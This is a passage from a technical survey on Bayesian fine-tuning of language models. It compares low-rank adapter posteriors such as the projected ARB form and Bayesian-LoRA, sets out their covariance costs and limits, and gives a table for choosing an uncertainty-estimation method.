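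The two factors bring back the familiar redundancy, since doubling $A$ and halving $B$ leaves the update unchanged. *Bayesian Fine-tuning in Projected Subspaces* (Dubovik, Marszałek and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by writing the update as $ARB$, where $A$ and $B$ are fixed and only the small square matrix $R$ has a posterior. By default, $A$ and $B$ come from the strongest components of the pretrained matrix. If both have full rank, different values of $R$ give different updates, so the factorisation adds no flat directions.

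The saving also makes correlations affordable. Consider 64 adapted matrices of size $4{,}096 \times 4{,}096$ at rank 8.

| Posterior over | Weights | Entries in a full covariance matrix |
|---|---|---|
| $A$ and $B$ (LoRA) | 4.2 million | $8.8 \times 10^{12}$ |
| $R$ only | 4,096 | 8.4 million |

Dubovik and colleagues fit the posterior over $R$ with SWAG or a Laplace approximation, on models with up to seven billion weights. They report that a rank-2 covariance is often enough in this small space, but not for the original LoRA factors. This directly supports choosing the coordinates before the covariance.

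In *Bayesian-LoRA*, Lin, Guan and colleagues (2026) keep both factors random and add correlations within each. A small random matrix, transformed by an invertible neural network, generates the entries of $A$, and a separate matrix generates those of $B$. This requires about 1.2 times the training resources of LoRA and 0.42 million extra parameters. The paper reports reductions of up to 84% in calibration error and 76% in negative log-likelihood on models with 7 to 30 billion weights.

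Those figures are best cases, and they don't isolate the value of correlations. Lin and colleagues trained with label smoothing, which on its own makes a classifier less confident, so a fair comparison would need the same smoothing in every baseline. Their posterior also treats $A$ and $B$ as independent, which rules out the correlations that would let one factor compensate for the other. The $ARB$ form is small enough to make a cleaner experiment practical, one that keeps the adapter, prior and optimiser fixed and changes only whether the covariance is diagonal or full.

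No adapter posterior covers uncertainty in the frozen weights. If the base model learned a false fact, every sampled adapter starts from the same error. The adapter's shape also limits the uncertainty it can represent. With a fixed $B$ of rank 8, the adapter doesn't change the layer's output for any activation vector $x$ with $Bx=0$, whatever the value of $R$. In a layer of width 4,096, these vectors form a 4,088-dimensional subspace. An unfamiliar question whose activations lie mostly in that subspace would produce almost no spread in the predictions, however little the fine-tuning data covered it.

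### Choosing among these methods

The table is for cases where a single Gaussian has failed one of the earlier tests, or where the variance is too important to estimate with a single Gaussian.

| Model | Budget | Inputs that matter | First option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to about 100,000 weights, modest dataset | 120,000 full-dataset gradients per chain | Familiar inputs and gaps, with a separate test in the gaps | MILE with several chains |
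| Up to tens of millions of weights | Several training runs plus sampling | Familiar inputs | pSMILE or cyclical Langevin sampling |
| Any network that one can afford to train repeatedly | Several training runs | Familiar inputs and mild shifts | Deep ensemble |
| Few input features, known smoothness or cycles | One training run with extra matrix work | Gaps and distant inputs | Function-space inference with a Gaussian process prior |
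| One trained network, no retraining | About one pass through the data | Inputs close to the training data | Full covariance over the last layer |
| Language model with billions of weights | Little more than ordinary fine-tuning | Questions like those in the fine-tuning data | Posterior over $R$ with correlations |
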